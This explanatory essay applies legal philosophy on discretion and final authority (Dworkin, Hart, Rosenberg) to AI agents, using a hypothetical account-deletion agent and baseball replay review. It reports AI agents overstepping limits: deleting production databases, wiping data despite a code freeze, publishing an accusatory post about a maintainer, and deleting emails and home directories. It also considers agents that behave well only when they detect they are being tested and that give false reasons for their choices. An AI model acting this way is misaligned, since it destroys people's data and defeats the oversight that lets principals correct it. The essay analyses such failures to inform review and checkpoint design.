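# Final Decisions by AI Agents That Nobody Can Review: Dworkin's Second Sense of Discretion

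## What is discretion as final authority?

Discretion as final authority is the freedom of a decision-maker whose decisions nobody else can review and reverse. The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished it in 1967 from two other senses of "discretion". A decision-maker can have this authority even under strict instructions. An umpire may have to apply a precise rule and may apply it wrongly, yet the call may still be final because no other official has the power to change it. An AI system has the same kind of authority when it does something that nobody checks beforehand and nobody can undo afterwards, such as permanently deleting a customer's records.

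### Agents, principals, tool calls and checkpoints

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions in the world through software tools, whereas a chatbot only produces text. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a policy paper from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes an agent as working in a loop. The agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes the task or needs something from a person. For example, a model without tools can read the receipts from a business trip, but it needs access to the employer's expense system to file them.

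The agent acts through a tool call, in which the model outputs the name of a tool and its inputs, and ordinary software carries out the request. The blog of the Model Context Protocol (2026), an open standard for connecting models to tools, gives an example. A user asks an agent to clean up old files, the agent calls a tool named "delete_file", and the program in which the agent runs shows the user a list of the files to be deleted before it deletes any.

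That dialog is a checkpoint, where an action waits for someone's approval before it runs. In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority recommends checkpoints for irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. Whether a checkpoint exists depends on the software around the model. Under the Model Context Protocol, a tool's developer can label it as destructive, but the label is only a hint, and programs differ in how strictly they act on it. Without the dialog, the same call with the same inputs runs immediately.

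The principal is the person or organisation that gives the agent its task and on whose behalf it acts. The word comes from the law of agency. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes the definition in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an authoritative summary of American law on the subject, under which one person, the principal, agrees that another shall act on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control, and the other agrees to do so. Because that definition covers two persons, "principal" has a looser meaning when the agent is an AI, and using the word does not yet establish who is responsible for the result.

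### Dworkin's three senses

Dworkin drew his distinctions while arguing against the legal positivists, above all H. L. A. Hart, who held that judges exercise discretion in cases that the legal rules leave unsettled. In *The Model of Rules*, Dworkin (1967) replied that this claim is trivial on some readings of "discretion" and mistaken on another, and that the positivists had moved from a trivial claim to the mistaken one.

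Dworkin held that the word "discretion" makes sense only when someone has the job of making decisions under standards set by a particular authority. He compared discretion to the hole in a doughnut, which exists only as the space left open by a surrounding belt of restriction. Saying that an official "has discretion" is therefore incomplete without saying under which standards or relative to which authority, since the same official may have discretion from one standpoint and none from another. For example, a company may let an agent choose which records to delete while the law forbids deleting some of them. The agent then has discretion over those records relative to the company's instructions, but not relative to the law.

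In the first of Dworkin's senses, an official has discretion when the standards do not apply mechanically and call for judgment. For example, a lieutenant orders a sergeant to take his five most experienced men on patrol. The order is clear, but experience is hard to measure, so the sergeant has to weigh years of service against, say, time under fire. Instructions to AI agents often require the same kind of judgment. Kolt discusses a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months from an investment of $100,000. The target is exact, but the agent has to work out which platforms it may use, what unstated limits apply to its conduct and when to consult the user. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, brought the legal debate to AI chiefly in this sense of discretion as judgment. They studied the latitude of the people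 and algorithms that label one model output as better or safer than another, often under principles that conflict. They also noted that courts have built-in means of review and correction that this labelling lacks, but they measured how the judgments are made, not the lack of review.

Discretion in Dworkin's second sense, as final authority, means only that nobody else can review and reverse a decision. His example is the baseball umpire at second base, who decides whether the ball or the runner got there first. The head umpire has no power to substitute his own view if he disagrees. The second-base umpire has this kind of discretion even when the call is easy and takes no real judgment.

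Dworkin illustrated the third sense by changing the order given to the sergeant. The lieutenant now tells him to pick any five men he chooses and sets no standard for the choice. Similarly, the judge at a dog show may judge the airedales before the boxers if the rules set no sequence of events. Dworkin called this the strong sense because the authority's standards do not bind the official on the issue in question.

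Dworkin called the first two senses of discretion weak because in both the official is still bound by a standard. A sergeant told to pick his five most experienced men is wrong if he takes a recruit, however difficult the selection. An umpire is wrong if he calls a runner out who had beaten the ball, even though nobody can appeal the call. Hart had already distinguished a final decision from an infallible one. An official whose discretion is weak in this sense may still have a great deal of power, because he has the last word.

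Strong discretion does not exempt anyone from ordinary standards of sense and fairness, which apply to almost everything people do. If the sergeant may pick any five men and picks them stupidly or out of malice, people can still criticise him, but they cannot accuse him of disobeying the lieutenant's order in his choice of men.

### The boxing referee

Final authority is a distinct sense of discretion, though it can look like one of the others under a new name because the senses overlap in everyday cases. Dworkin separates it from them with an example. Suppose the rules of boxing require the referee to award a round to the more aggressive fighter, "with discretion in selecting him". What do the last words add?

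The added words must mean that the referee's selection is final. They cannot mean that he may choose whichever fighter he likes, since the rule has just told him to choose the more aggressive one. They could mean that telling who was more aggressive takes judgment, but everyone knows that already, so the words would add nothing. Dworkin gave the same reading to the case of a lieutenant who orders the sergeant to select the five men he deems most experienced and then adds that the sergeant has discretion to choose them. In both cases the standard still applies, and the added words mean that nobody may review the choice.

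The argument assumes that people do not add words that add nothing to the meaning. Drafters of rules sometimes do, so the argument does not establish what the phrase means in every rulebook. The example still shows that final authority and strong discretion are different, because it describes a coherent position in which someone has a definite standard to meet and nobody above him decides whether he met it.

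Lawyers had drawn much the same distinction. Christie (1986), in *An Essay on Discretion*, matched Dworkin's second sense with what the law professor Maurice Rosenberg had called secondary discretion, which gives a trial judge "a right to be wrong without incurring reversal". Rosenberg illustrated it with two college football games. In 1940 an official mistakenly gave Cornell a fifth down against Dartmouth, one more attempt than the rules allow, and Cornell scored on it to win. Cornell later conceded the game voluntarily, but no official could take the win away. In 1961 officials wrongly extended a game between Syracuse and Notre Dame after a penalty, and Notre Dame won 17–15 with the extra kick. Everyone agreed that the officials had erred in both games, but their decisions were not reversed.

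Christie also took up the cynical reply that if others will enforce a decision even when they think it wrong, the power to make it is no different in practice from a power to decide as one pleases. He answered that the two kinds of decision are open to different criticism. Anyone can call either kind foolish or counterproductive, but only a decision under a standard can also be wrong. That difference is real, though it may seem small to the team that lost, because a wrong decision denies the losing side a result it was entitled to. The soldiers whom the sergeant passed over when he could pick any five had no such entitlement.

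In a court, this kind of finality usually has limits. When a higher court defers to a trial judge's refusal of a new trial, for example, it presumes the ruling is correct and intervenes only if the judge has abused the discretion. Christie pointed out that secondary discretion is mostly this presumption. The second-base umpire in Dworkin's example is the pure case, since nobody could overrule him on any ground.

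Christie also objected that Dworkin places discretion only where an authority has set standards, yet defines its strong form as the absence of standards. These two claims are more compatible than Christie allowed. A sergeant told to pick any five of his men for a patrol must still pick five, and from his own men, but the order doesn't settle which five. Dworkin made this point by comparing discretion to the hole in a doughnut. Christie's own proposal is more useful. He argued that we should speak of discretion wherever people are accountable for their choices, whether or not fairly specific standards exist. People can be accountable in this sense even when no one can reverse their decisions. For example, a league may drop an umpire for bad calls even though all of those calls stand.

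### The last word by class of decision

Dworkin described final authority as arising in organisations where some officials rank above others, but where the pattern of authority varies with the class of decision. The head umpire generally outranks the umpire at second base but has no say over this one call. An organisation therefore assigns the last word issue by issue, and can give it to a junior official.

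The rules of baseball explicitly give umpires this kind of final authority. According to Baseball Rules Academy's *8.02 Appeal of Umpire Decisions*, no umpire may criticise, seek to reverse or interfere with a colleague's decision unless the colleague asks. But the umpire in Dworkin's example has since lost this authority. When MLB, the North American major league, expanded video replay for the 2014 season, it let managers challenge certain calls and put umpires in a New York command centre to rule on them. According to MLB's *Replay Review*, the league extended review in 2016 to all force plays, in which a runner has to reach the next base before a fielder holding the ball touches it. The test for an out at second base is the same as it was in 1967, but the umpires in New York now make the final decision when a call is reviewed.

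People who deploy AI agents now routinely make allocations of this sort. In Anthropic's products, a user can set each kind of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". A user might let the agent read a calendar freely but keep the final decision on whether to send an invitation. The settings distribute decisions, much as the rules of baseball do, rather than giving the agent a rank.

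### A company deletes its inactive accounts

Suppose that a company keeps several hundred thousand customer accounts and wants fewer. It gives an AI agent access to the customer database and a tool that deletes accounts, along with this instruction: delete customer accounts inactive for 24 months. To keep discretion as judgment out of the picture, suppose too that the company defines "inactive" exactly, as no login during the 24 months before the day of deletion. (Had it left the word open, the agent would have to decide whether a customer who never logs in but pays every invoice counts as inactive.)

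The agent's standard for deleting accounts and the review of its deletions can change independently. The company can keep the 24-month rule or tell the agent to delete whichever accounts it chooses. In either case, a person with authority over the database may be able to stop a deletion at a checkpoint or restore the account later, or there may be no checkpoint and no surviving copy. IMDA similarly attributes an agent's autonomy to both its instructions and the level of human involvement, but it then combines the two into a single scale from less autonomy to more. That scale would not show whether an agent has more autonomy because its instructions are looser or because it has lost a reviewer.

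| | A person can stop or undo the deletion | Nobody can stop or undo the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| **"Delete accounts inactive for 24 months"** | Case 1: neither final authority nor strong discretion | Case 2: final authority only |
| **"Delete whichever accounts you choose"** | Case 3: strong discretion only | Case 4: final authority and strong discretion |

Suppose the agent deletes the account of a customer who logged in last week. In case 1, the deletion breaks the company's rule, but an employee who notices can restore the account. In case 2, it breaks the same rule, and nobody can restore the account. In case 3, the deletion breaks no instruction, because the company didn't specify which accounts to delete, but an employee may still restore the account on finding that it belonged to the company's largest customer. In case 4, the company has permanently lost that customer's records.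 It can call the choice stupid, but the agent didn't break any instruction about which accounts to delete.

A manager might describe any of the last three cases as the agent having "discretion over deletions", and might not notice which one the company has set up. Wording the instruction like the boxing rule helps to tell them apart. "Delete accounts inactive for 24 months, with discretion in selecting them" cannot mean that the agent may choose freely, because it specifies which accounts to delete, and it defines inactivity so exactly that there is almost nothing to judge. If the final phrase means anything, it means that nobody will check the agent's selection, which is case 2.

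## Is an agent that nobody can overrule still bound by its instructions?

In case 2 of the deletion example, the agent clearly seems to break the company's 24-month rule when it deletes the account of a customer who logged in last week, even though nobody can restore the account. Some legal thinkers would disagree, because they think a rule does not bind the agent if it makes no difference to the outcome. Here, the account is gone whatever anyone says about the rule.

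### Whoever has the last word makes the rule

Benjamin Hoadly, an early eighteenth-century English bishop, held that the real lawgiver is whoever has absolute authority to interpret a law, not the person who first wrote it. The American jurist John Chipman Gray often repeated the remark, and lawyers know a later version, the slogan that the law is what the courts say it is.

In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, chapter VII of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart sets out the case for this view before answering it. Once a supreme court has stated the law, saying it was wrong changes nobody's rights or duties. A legislature can cancel the decision's effect by statute, but the need for a statute only confirms that calling the decision wrong changed nothing. Distinguishing a court whose decisions are final from a court that cannot err then looks pedantic. And if the court cannot err, no rule constrains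 it. By the same reasoning, the company's instruction would mean "delete whichever accounts you delete", and case 2 would be no different from case 4.

Tallarita, in *Calling Balls and Strikes* (2026), retells a story in which Bill Klem, who umpired eighteen World Series, takes a view like Hoadly's. When Klem hesitated over a pitch, the batter asked whether it was a ball or a strike, and Klem replied, "Sonny, it ain't nothing 'til I call it." The literary theorist Stanley Fish liked the story because he thought that those who hold official power determine what counts as true. Baseball's rulebook makes the umpire's call count, but it also tells him what to call. It defines a strike as a legal pitch "when so called by the umpire", which seems to support Klem, and then lists seven circumstances in which the umpire should call one, such as when the batter swings and misses or when the ball passes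 through the strike zone.

### Hart's three games

Hart's answer to the sceptic rests on the same difference. He starts from a game with no official scorer. The players keep score themselves by applying the scoring rule, and they mostly agree. A player who announces the score is applying the rule as best she can. She isn't predicting anyone's ruling, because nobody has the job of making one.

Now suppose that the players appoint a scorer and add a rule that his rulings are final. In one sense, the score is then whatever he says it is, since only his count decides who wins. But the scoring rule hasn't changed, and he has a duty to apply it. The added rule only settles whose application of it is final. A player who disagrees with him is still applying the scoring rule, although her count no longer affects the result. The players can settle disputes quickly, but they must accept the rulings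 of someone who may make honest mistakes, be drunk or cheat.

Hart then describes a different game, "scorer's discretion", whose only scoring rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses. He allows that people might get some amusement from it if the scorer chose with some regularity. But the players could only guess what score he would announce, and he could never make a mistake, because there would be no standard for his choice to meet.

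So "the score is what the scorer says it is" can mean that his rulings settle the result, or that there is no scoring rule apart from his rulings. The sceptic shows that the first meaning is true, then relies on the second. The same distinction applies to the deletion agent. Under the 24-month rule, an employee who reads the log and says "that one was a mistake" is applying the rule, and she may be right even though the account is gone. If the company had instead told the agent to delete whichever accounts it chose, an employee who expected the account to survive would only have made a wrong prediction.

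On Hart's account, a final ruling can be wrong because the scoring rule has a core of settled meaning. Like any rule, it also has doubtful cases, where the scorer has to choose. But if the scorer records a run when the batsman never moved, any player can see the error. The company's rule has almost no doubtful cases, since checking a deletion means comparing two dates.

Hart conceded to the sceptic that a game of cricket can survive a few absurd rulings but not any number of them. If the scorer's errors become frequent, or if he openly rejects the scoring rule, then either the players stop accepting his rulings or they accept them and are now playing a different game, "scorer's discretion". Hart didn't say how many errors this takes. He thought the same could happen with courts if most of their rulings ignored even the clearest Acts of Parliament and everyone accepted this. But the possibility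 of such a change doesn't show that it has already happened, just as the possibility that people might one day break all their promises doesn't show that promises bind no one today.

Dworkin made a related reply in *The Model of Rules* to a group he called nominalists, who regarded "the law" and "legal obligation" as myths. Some of them argued that judges always have discretion, even where a clear rule applies, because judges are the final arbiters of the law. Dworkin answered that this is discretion only in the sense of final authority. The fact that no higher authority reviews the highest court has no bearing on whether rules or principles bind it. The nominalists' argument also oddly implies that the same statute binds a trial judge, whom other courts can reverse, but not a supreme court justice.

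### The right to be wrong

Rosenberg's "right to be wrong" belongs to what he called secondary discretion, as opposed to primary discretion, where no rule constrains the choice. In *Appellate Review of Trial Court Discretion*, a talk to federal appellate judges, Rosenberg (1975) also called primary discretion "decision-liberating" and secondary discretion "review-limiting". A jury has decision-liberating discretion if it must recommend life imprisonment or death without any standards for choosing. A trial judge's discretion over requests for a new trial is usually review-limiting. Rosenberg added that review-limiting discretion also covers harmful mistakes, in rulings that may have mattered a great deal to the party that lost.

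In 1923 the Supreme Court of Delaware said that an exercise of discretion may be erroneous and yet legal. That is, a ruling can fail to meet the standard for such rulings and still stand. Rosenberg thought that a layperson would find the court's statement baffling.

Rosenberg reported that people had called primary discretion "umpire's discretion", on the idea that the official makes up the rules as he goes along. The name is confusing because Dworkin's umpire at second base can't make up the rules. That description fits Hart's scorer's discretion much better.

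Rosenberg used *Skidmore v. Baltimore & Ohio Railway* (1948) to illustrate the most complete kind of discretion. The case seems at first to support the sceptic, because the trial judge's decision appears to have been free of any standard as well as of review. The railway asked him to have the jury return five special verdicts, which are separate findings on particular questions. He refused, and the jury simply awarded the injured worker $30,000. All three appellate judges thought special verdicts would have been better, but they upheld the refusal because the trial judge could refuse "for any reason or no reason whatever".

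But the appellate court said that it could not hold that the trial judge had erred, rather than that he had erred and the error would stand. The appellate judges thought his choice unwise but found no rule that required him to choose otherwise. Like the agent in case 4, he had strong discretion as well as final authority. He had strong discretion because the rules of procedure left the choice to him, not because nobody could review it.

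### Baseball adds a reviewer

Baseball offers a way to test whether a rule can bind an official whose decisions nobody can review, because the game has changed who makes the final decision. In 1956 the umpire Babe Pinelli called a third strike on Dale Mitchell, which completed the only perfect game in World Series history. Nobody could reverse the call. As Tallarita recounts, Mitchell insisted the pitch was outside the strike zone, while the biologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that by long custom a batter in that situation had to swing at anything close, so Pinelli was right. Their disagreement would make no sense in a game of scorer's discretion, where the call would be correct simply because Pinelli made it.

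Only some of an umpire's decisions are final. The rule printed by Baseball Rules Academy makes judgment calls final, including safe or out and ball or strike, but it lets a manager appeal a decision that may conflict with the rules. *What Do Umpires Do Exactly?* (Piacente, 2017) describes an appeal of this kind that succeeded in 1983. The umpires had disallowed a home run by George Brett of Kansas City and called him out because he had put pine tar too far up his bat. Lee MacPhail, the president of the American League, agreed that the bat broke the rules but overturned the decision because he held that games should be decided by play rather than technicalities. A reviewer can evidently reverse officials who followed the text of a rule, so a reversal doesn't prove that they were wrong. A final decision may also be incorrect, since officials whom nobody reviews can depart from the rules.

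MLB's video replay began in 2008 with disputed home runs and now covers calls at second base, the kind Dworkin used as his example. Close Call Sports (2026), a website about umpiring, reports a game in which the second-base umpire called a Chicago Cubs runner safe, the New York Mets' manager challenged the call, and the replay officials changed it to out. The runner had touched the base but briefly lost contact with it, and a fielder tagged him while he was off it. The website checked the replay officials' ruling against the rulebook and judged it technically correct, with some doubt about an official comment on the rule. So people now assess the replay officials' final decision as they used to assess the umpire's.

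MLB made all of this possible without having to redefine an out. Its replay regulations (MLB, 2024) provide for review of "certain disputed calls" and define a call as a judgment by the umpires.

Balls and strikes in baseball are a less clear-cut case. MLB (2025) announced in September that from the 2026 season a batter, pitcher or catcher could challenge the umpire's call by tapping his hat or helmet. Twelve cameras track the pitch, and the system upholds or overturns the call in about 15 seconds. Each team starts with two challenges and keeps the ones it wins. According to *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (Associated Press, 2026), players made 10,557 challenges in the first season and won 5,686, or a little over two successful challenges per game. Catchers succeeded 59% of the time, batters 49% and pitchers 40%.

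Those percentages are a poor measure of how often umpires are wrong in general, because players challenge only the calls they doubt and lose a challenge when they are mistaken. In MLB's 2025 spring training trial, players challenged 2.6% of called pitches and won 52.2% of those challenges, so about 1.4% of all called pitches were overturned.

MLB also changed the strike zone while it was adding the review. Baseball Savant (2026), the league's statistics site, explains that through 2025 the zone on its charts sat at the front of home plate and depended on the batter's stance. Since 2026 it has sat at the middle of the plate and extended from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height, so he can no longer make it smaller by crouching. Michigan Public (2025) reports that officials had already lowered the automated zone during minor-league tests, after players said it was taller than they expected.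 The 2026 challenges therefore measure umpires against the new zone, and nobody can use the 54% to work out how often umpires in 1967 missed the old one.

UmpScorecards' *Automated Balls and Strikes*, a notice from a website that grades umpires, goes further and treats the challenge system as a formal redefinition of a strike, on the grounds that a zone that can overturn umpires is the operative definition. This is close to Bishop Hoadly's argument, with cameras in place of the interpreter. The website had good practical reasons to adopt the new zone for its statistics, but MLB set the zone's dimensions in a rule, and the cameras have to apply that rule too. If someone knocked a camera out of line by an inch, the system would overturn some correct calls, and those reversals would be wrong even though they were final.

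Still, the episode suggests that reviewers often make a standard more exact when they start to apply it. Rosenberg described the same thing in an Iowa case. During a midday recess, a juror asked the defendant, Lynch, who ran the county poor farm, if he could see the place. Lynch showed him round and gave him lunch. The trial judge looked into the matter carefully and let the verdict for Lynch stand, but the state supreme court ordered a new trial. According to Rosenberg, from then on a verdict could not stand if the winning litigant had entertained a juror in this way. A company that puts a reviewer over its deletion agent may also have to settle points nobody had thought about, such as whether an automatic login by a phone app counts as a login.

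### When there is no law to apply

American administrative law, which governs federal agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration, also ties review to standards, but the inference runs in the opposite direction from the sceptic's. The Administrative Procedure Act, which lets people challenge agencies' actions in court, exempts actions "committed to agency discretion by law". In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), as Christie notes, the Supreme Court limited this exception to rare cases where a statute is so broad that there is "no law to apply".

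The Court applied the exception in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Prisoners sentenced to death by lethal injection in Oklahoma and Texas asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of drugs it had not approved for executions. The agency refused, and they sued. The Court held that judges cannot review a decision when the statute gives them no meaningful standard for judging it. It presumed that an agency's refusal to take enforcement action is such a decision, unless Congress has set guidelines for enforcement.

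In *Chaney*, the Court reasoned that a decision can't be reviewed if there is no standard to judge it by. The sceptic relies on the converse, that a decision has no standard if it can't be reviewed, which doesn't follow from the Court's reasoning. The Administrative Procedure Act has a separate exception, not the one at issue in *Chaney*, for cases where another statute forbids review, and Congress can forbid review of a decision while regulating it in detail. An official who makes such a decision is like the second-base umpire in Dworkin's 1967 article, who must apply the rules even though the head umpire can't overrule him.

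*Chaney* also helps explain what a reviewer could do in case 3, where the company has told the agent to delete whichever accounts it chooses. She cannot check whether the agent chose the right accounts, because the instruction doesn't say which ones are right. She can only ask whether she would have chosen differently. A company may still want to give her that power, which courts are reluctant to claim. But if it wants her to find errors, it has to first give the agent a rule for choosing accounts.

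### Testing the deletion agent

If nobody corrects the agent in case 2, how could anyone tell whether it is applying the deletion rule or some preference of its own? Hart gave two conditions for saying that a rule binds judges whose decisions are final. The judges must generally comply with the rule, and when one of them departs from it, most people must treat this as wrong and criticise it seriously, even though the decision stands.

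These conditions need some adjustment for an agent, since Hart was describing rules that exist only because most judges accept them. Shiner (2011), in *Hart on Judicial Discretion*, points out that Dworkin's sergeant has a lieutenant above him, whereas a court that follows its own earlier decisions has no such superior in view. The deletion agent is like the sergeant, because the company made the 24-month rule and the agent cannot repeal it by disobeying it. Whether the rule applies to the agent therefore depends on the company. The company can separately investigate whether the agent follows the rule, even if it cannot restore any deleted accounts.

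The company can start by copying every customer's last login date to a place the agent cannot alter, since deleting an account may also destroy that date. An employee can then check each deletion against the copied date. Suppose the agent deletes 40,000 accounts, and 39,990 of them had seen no login for 24 months. That would satisfy Hart's condition of general compliance. But the employee should also check the remaining accounts, because an agent that deleted only the inactive accounts of customers who had never paid anything would make no wrong deletions but leave much of its task undone.

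Even a good record might reflect a preference that happens to agree with the rule. For example, the agent may tend to delete accounts that take up little storage, and most inactive accounts may be small. The company should then check how the agent treats large accounts that nobody has opened for three years and small ones whose owners logged in yesterday. It can add such accounts to a copy of the database, where mistakes do no harm. It can also change the rule for the copy from 24 months of inactivity to 36. An agent that applies the rule will keep the accounts last used between 24 and 36 months ago, while an agent that goes by size will delete the same accounts as before.

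Umpires faced something like this test in 2026. UmpScorecards found early signs that they were adjusting to the new strike zone, as one would expect of people who try to call whatever zone the league gives them. But players could now challenge their calls, which gave umpires another reason to adjust. Tests on a copy of the database have the same problem, because people can correct the agent's mistakes there. An agent that can tell the copy from the real database might follow the rule only in the copy, so the company also needs the record of real deletions.

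The agent's own explanations are weaker evidence. Hart imagined judges who decide as they like, then pick a rule and pretend it fits the case. A model can likewise write "inactive since 2023" next to an account that it selected for another reason. But Hart allowed that a judge may decide by intuition, without consciously consulting a rule, provided that he justifies the decision by a rule he was already disposed to observe. Tests like those just described can show whether an agent has such a disposition. They cannot show that it accepts the rule in the way a judge does, but the company's rule does not depend on the agent's acceptance.

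An agent could also settle into a consistent rule that isn't the company's. Umpires did this with the strike zone. Tallarita notes that in the 1970s the top of the zone they called dropped from the armpits to nearer the waist, although nobody had changed the written rule. Piacente counts twelve official redefinitions of the zone since 1876, but finds that league batting averages have stayed around .260, and infers that umpires have been following some rule other than the written one. Adaptation by pitchers and batters could also explain the steady averages. But calls that kept to a shared and fairly stable zone were not scorer's discretion either.

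A deletion agent might similarly come to delete accounts after 18 months, or to keep the account of anyone who pays an invoice. It would be predictable but still breaking its instructions. Unlike baseball's players and umpires, who had largely come to accept the unwritten strike zone, the company has not agreed to the agent's rule. If the company discovers the pattern and does nothing about it for years, employees may reasonably start to wonder which rule is in force.

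A looser instruction would not free the agent to follow its own preferences. In a 1963 essay that Tallarita discusses, Dworkin invented a version of baseball called "Policies", in which the umpire makes whatever calls best serve certain goals, such as reducing injuries. The umpire must use a lot of judgment, but he must serve the game's goals and not his own. Likewise, an agent told to cut storage costs while losing as few customers as possible must serve the company's goals, though the agent's mistakes would be harder for the company to prove.

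### Is an unenforced rule empty?

A critic may accept all this and still object that a rule is empty if breaking it has no consequences. On this view, when the employee with her log says that the agent was wrong about ten accounts, she is only expressing regret.

But a mistake can have consequences even when nobody can reverse it. Before players could challenge balls and strikes, MLB already used tracking systems to grade umpires' calls. According to Tallarita, a called strike outside the official zone counted as "incorrect" unless it fell within a small margin for error, but the result of the game stayed the same. A new labour agreement then cut that margin from two inches to three-quarters of an inch, and in 2025 players noticed that the zone had shrunk. Tallarita thinks the new grading probably explains the change. If so, umpires changed how they called pitches because of grades that could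 not reverse any call.

The critic can correctly reply that grading is a form of enforcement. But then the company can also enforce the rule in case 2. It can't restore the ten accounts, but it can take away the agent's deletion tool or replace the agent.

Rules also guide conduct before anyone makes a decision. When a pitcher aims for the edge of the strike zone and the batter decides whether to swing, both rely on the umpire to apply roughly the zone they expect. They did so for generations when nobody could challenge his call. The agent's instruction works in the same way if it leads the agent to pass over a customer who logged in last week, so that there is no deletion to reverse.

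The objection does hold if the company never compares the deletions with the login dates, ignores customers who complain and wouldn't care if the agent were choosing accounts by size. Hart's second condition then fails, because nobody treats a departure from the rule as wrong. The agent's instructions may still include the words "inactive for 24 months", but the company has in effect moved from case 2 to case 4. Removing the reviewer doesn't cause this by itself, but it makes it easier for the company to drift there unnoticed, since the reviewer was often the only person whose job involved looking at the deletions.

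## When is an AI agent's decision final in practice?

In case 2 of the deletion example, nobody can stop or undo what the agent does. This may be because a company rule leaves deletions to the agent, or because the company has no copy of the data. The agent may also finish before anyone has time to look. Or an employee may be able to restore the account easily but never learn that it was deleted.

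### Four ways a decision becomes final

An umpire's call is final because the rules make it final, even though a league official could physically announce a different result and change the scoreboard. Cornell's fifth-down win in 1940 would have been easy to undo, but no official had the authority to do it. A machine's decision can be final in the same way, as the calls of MLB's camera system now are on challenged pitches.

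A deletion can be final in practice even if no rule makes it final. The head of the company may have complete authority over the customer database, but she cannot have the deleted account restored if no copy survives. An action can also be irreversible without destroying anything. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of the ways agents fail their users, includes the case of a coding agent built on OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents. The maintainer of a software project rejected the agent's contribution because an AI had written it. The agent then looked up information about him and published a post accusing him of discriminatory gatekeeping. Whoever ran the agent could take the post down, but could not undo its effect on people who had already read it.

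Other decisions take effect before anyone can look at them. An agent that doesn't wait for its user at each step gives the user fewer chances to intervene. But speed alone only removes the chance to stop an action, and a company with a good backup of its database can still reverse a deletion that took one second.

A decision can also be final in practice because nobody knows about it. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) describes a user, Emily, who asks her agent which work emails she could archive or delete. The agent suggests some, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a handful of messages. Emily checks her mailbox and finds that she has lost nothing important. If she hadn't checked, the messages would have stayed deleted, even if she could have restored them easily. And if her mail service empties its bin after 30 days, a deletion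 she hadn't noticed would then become irreversible.

Dworkin's examples all involve finality by rule, where someone has decided who has final authority. A company can create the other kinds of finality without deciding to, for instance by not noticing that its backups have stopped working.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a software company, in nine seconds. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and it was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate system for testing. It ran into an obstacle and, according to PocketOS founder Jer Crane, decided "entirely on its own initiative" to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider.

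Tom's Hardware reported that Crane blamed Railway's design more than the agent, because Railway let software delete a volume without confirmation and kept the backups on the same volume as the data. The deletion therefore erased the backups too. Crane wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the newest backup he could recover was three months old. He alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but the deletion had already been over for most of that time.

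Railway at first indicated that it could not recover the data, but a few days later it did, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware. The deletion was final in the sense that nobody had time to stop it, but it turned out to be reversible. PocketOS, however, could not have restored the database on its own. Finality, like discretion, is relative, because it depends on whose power to reverse the decision we are considering.

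According to a daily.dev summary of Railway's blog post, the company then changed its system so that deletions requested by software stay reversible for 48 hours, as deletions made by hand in its dashboard already did. An agent can still make the same mistake just as fast, but the customer now has two days to notice and undo it.

Watching the agent would not have been enough, because few people could notice, understand and stop a deletion within nine seconds. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users who have had 750 sessions do so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupt it more, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving steps to watching and stepping in, which works for a task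 that goes wrong over several minutes.

### Did anyone give the agent the last word?

Nobody at PocketOS told the agent that it could delete live data, let alone that its decision to do so would be final. It is therefore doubtful that the agent had discretion as final authority.

The agent may have had only power, not discretion. A burglar who burns a family's letters does something nobody can reverse, but he has no discretion over the letters. For Dworkin, discretion comes with a job of making decisions, and the agent's job was a task in the test system. Zhang and colleagues made the same distinction in a simulated workplace they built to test agents. They left the agents able to delete files but did not count that ability as permission.

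An earlier case supports this answer even more clearly. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 an agent made by the software company Replit wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The user, Jason Lemkin, had explicitly reserved the final decision for himself by declaring a freeze on changes and telling the agent not to proceed without human approval. If the agent still had final authority over his data, then a principal cannot withhold such authority from an agent by telling it to wait for approval.

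Dworkin's phrase was "final authority", and a missing backup can make an agent's decision final without giving the agent any authority. If it were enough that nobody could reverse the decision, the burglar would have discretion too. The PocketOS agent would also have had final authority if Railway's disks were blank and lacked it if they were not, although PocketOS had assigned it exactly the same work either way. Still, for the customer whose records are gone, it makes little difference whether a rule or a missing backup made the decision final.

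One answer is that giving an agent access with no check amounts to giving it the final say. People often give others authority without saying so. If a shop manager lets a clerk grant refunds for years and never looks at them, the clerk has the final say on refunds, regardless of the rules in the staff handbook. The company in case 2 is in much the same position, because it assigned the deletions to the agent and set things up so that nobody would check or undo them.

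PocketOS had not done that. The agent used a token, a kind of software key, that the company had created for routine work on its web domains. Crane wrote that the company would never have stored the token if it had known it could also delete production volumes. He may have been careless to leave the token where an agent could find it, but that did not give the agent authority to decide what happened to those volumes.

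An agent's decision may be final in practice even if the principal knows about it. In July 2026, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI described an investigation into reports that the company's GPT-5.6 model had deleted users' files (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). The deletions happened most often when users had turned on "full access mode" and were running the agent without its usual protections, including automatic review. To create a temporary folder, the model would try to redefine the setting that names the user's home directory, and would then delete the home directory by mistake.

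These users had chosen to let the agent act without asking. They arguably gave it the final say on steps in its task, such as which temporary folders to remove, but they did not let it decide whether to keep all their personal files. Similarly, a homeowner who gives a builder the keys and goes on holiday has not let him decide whether to demolish the house.

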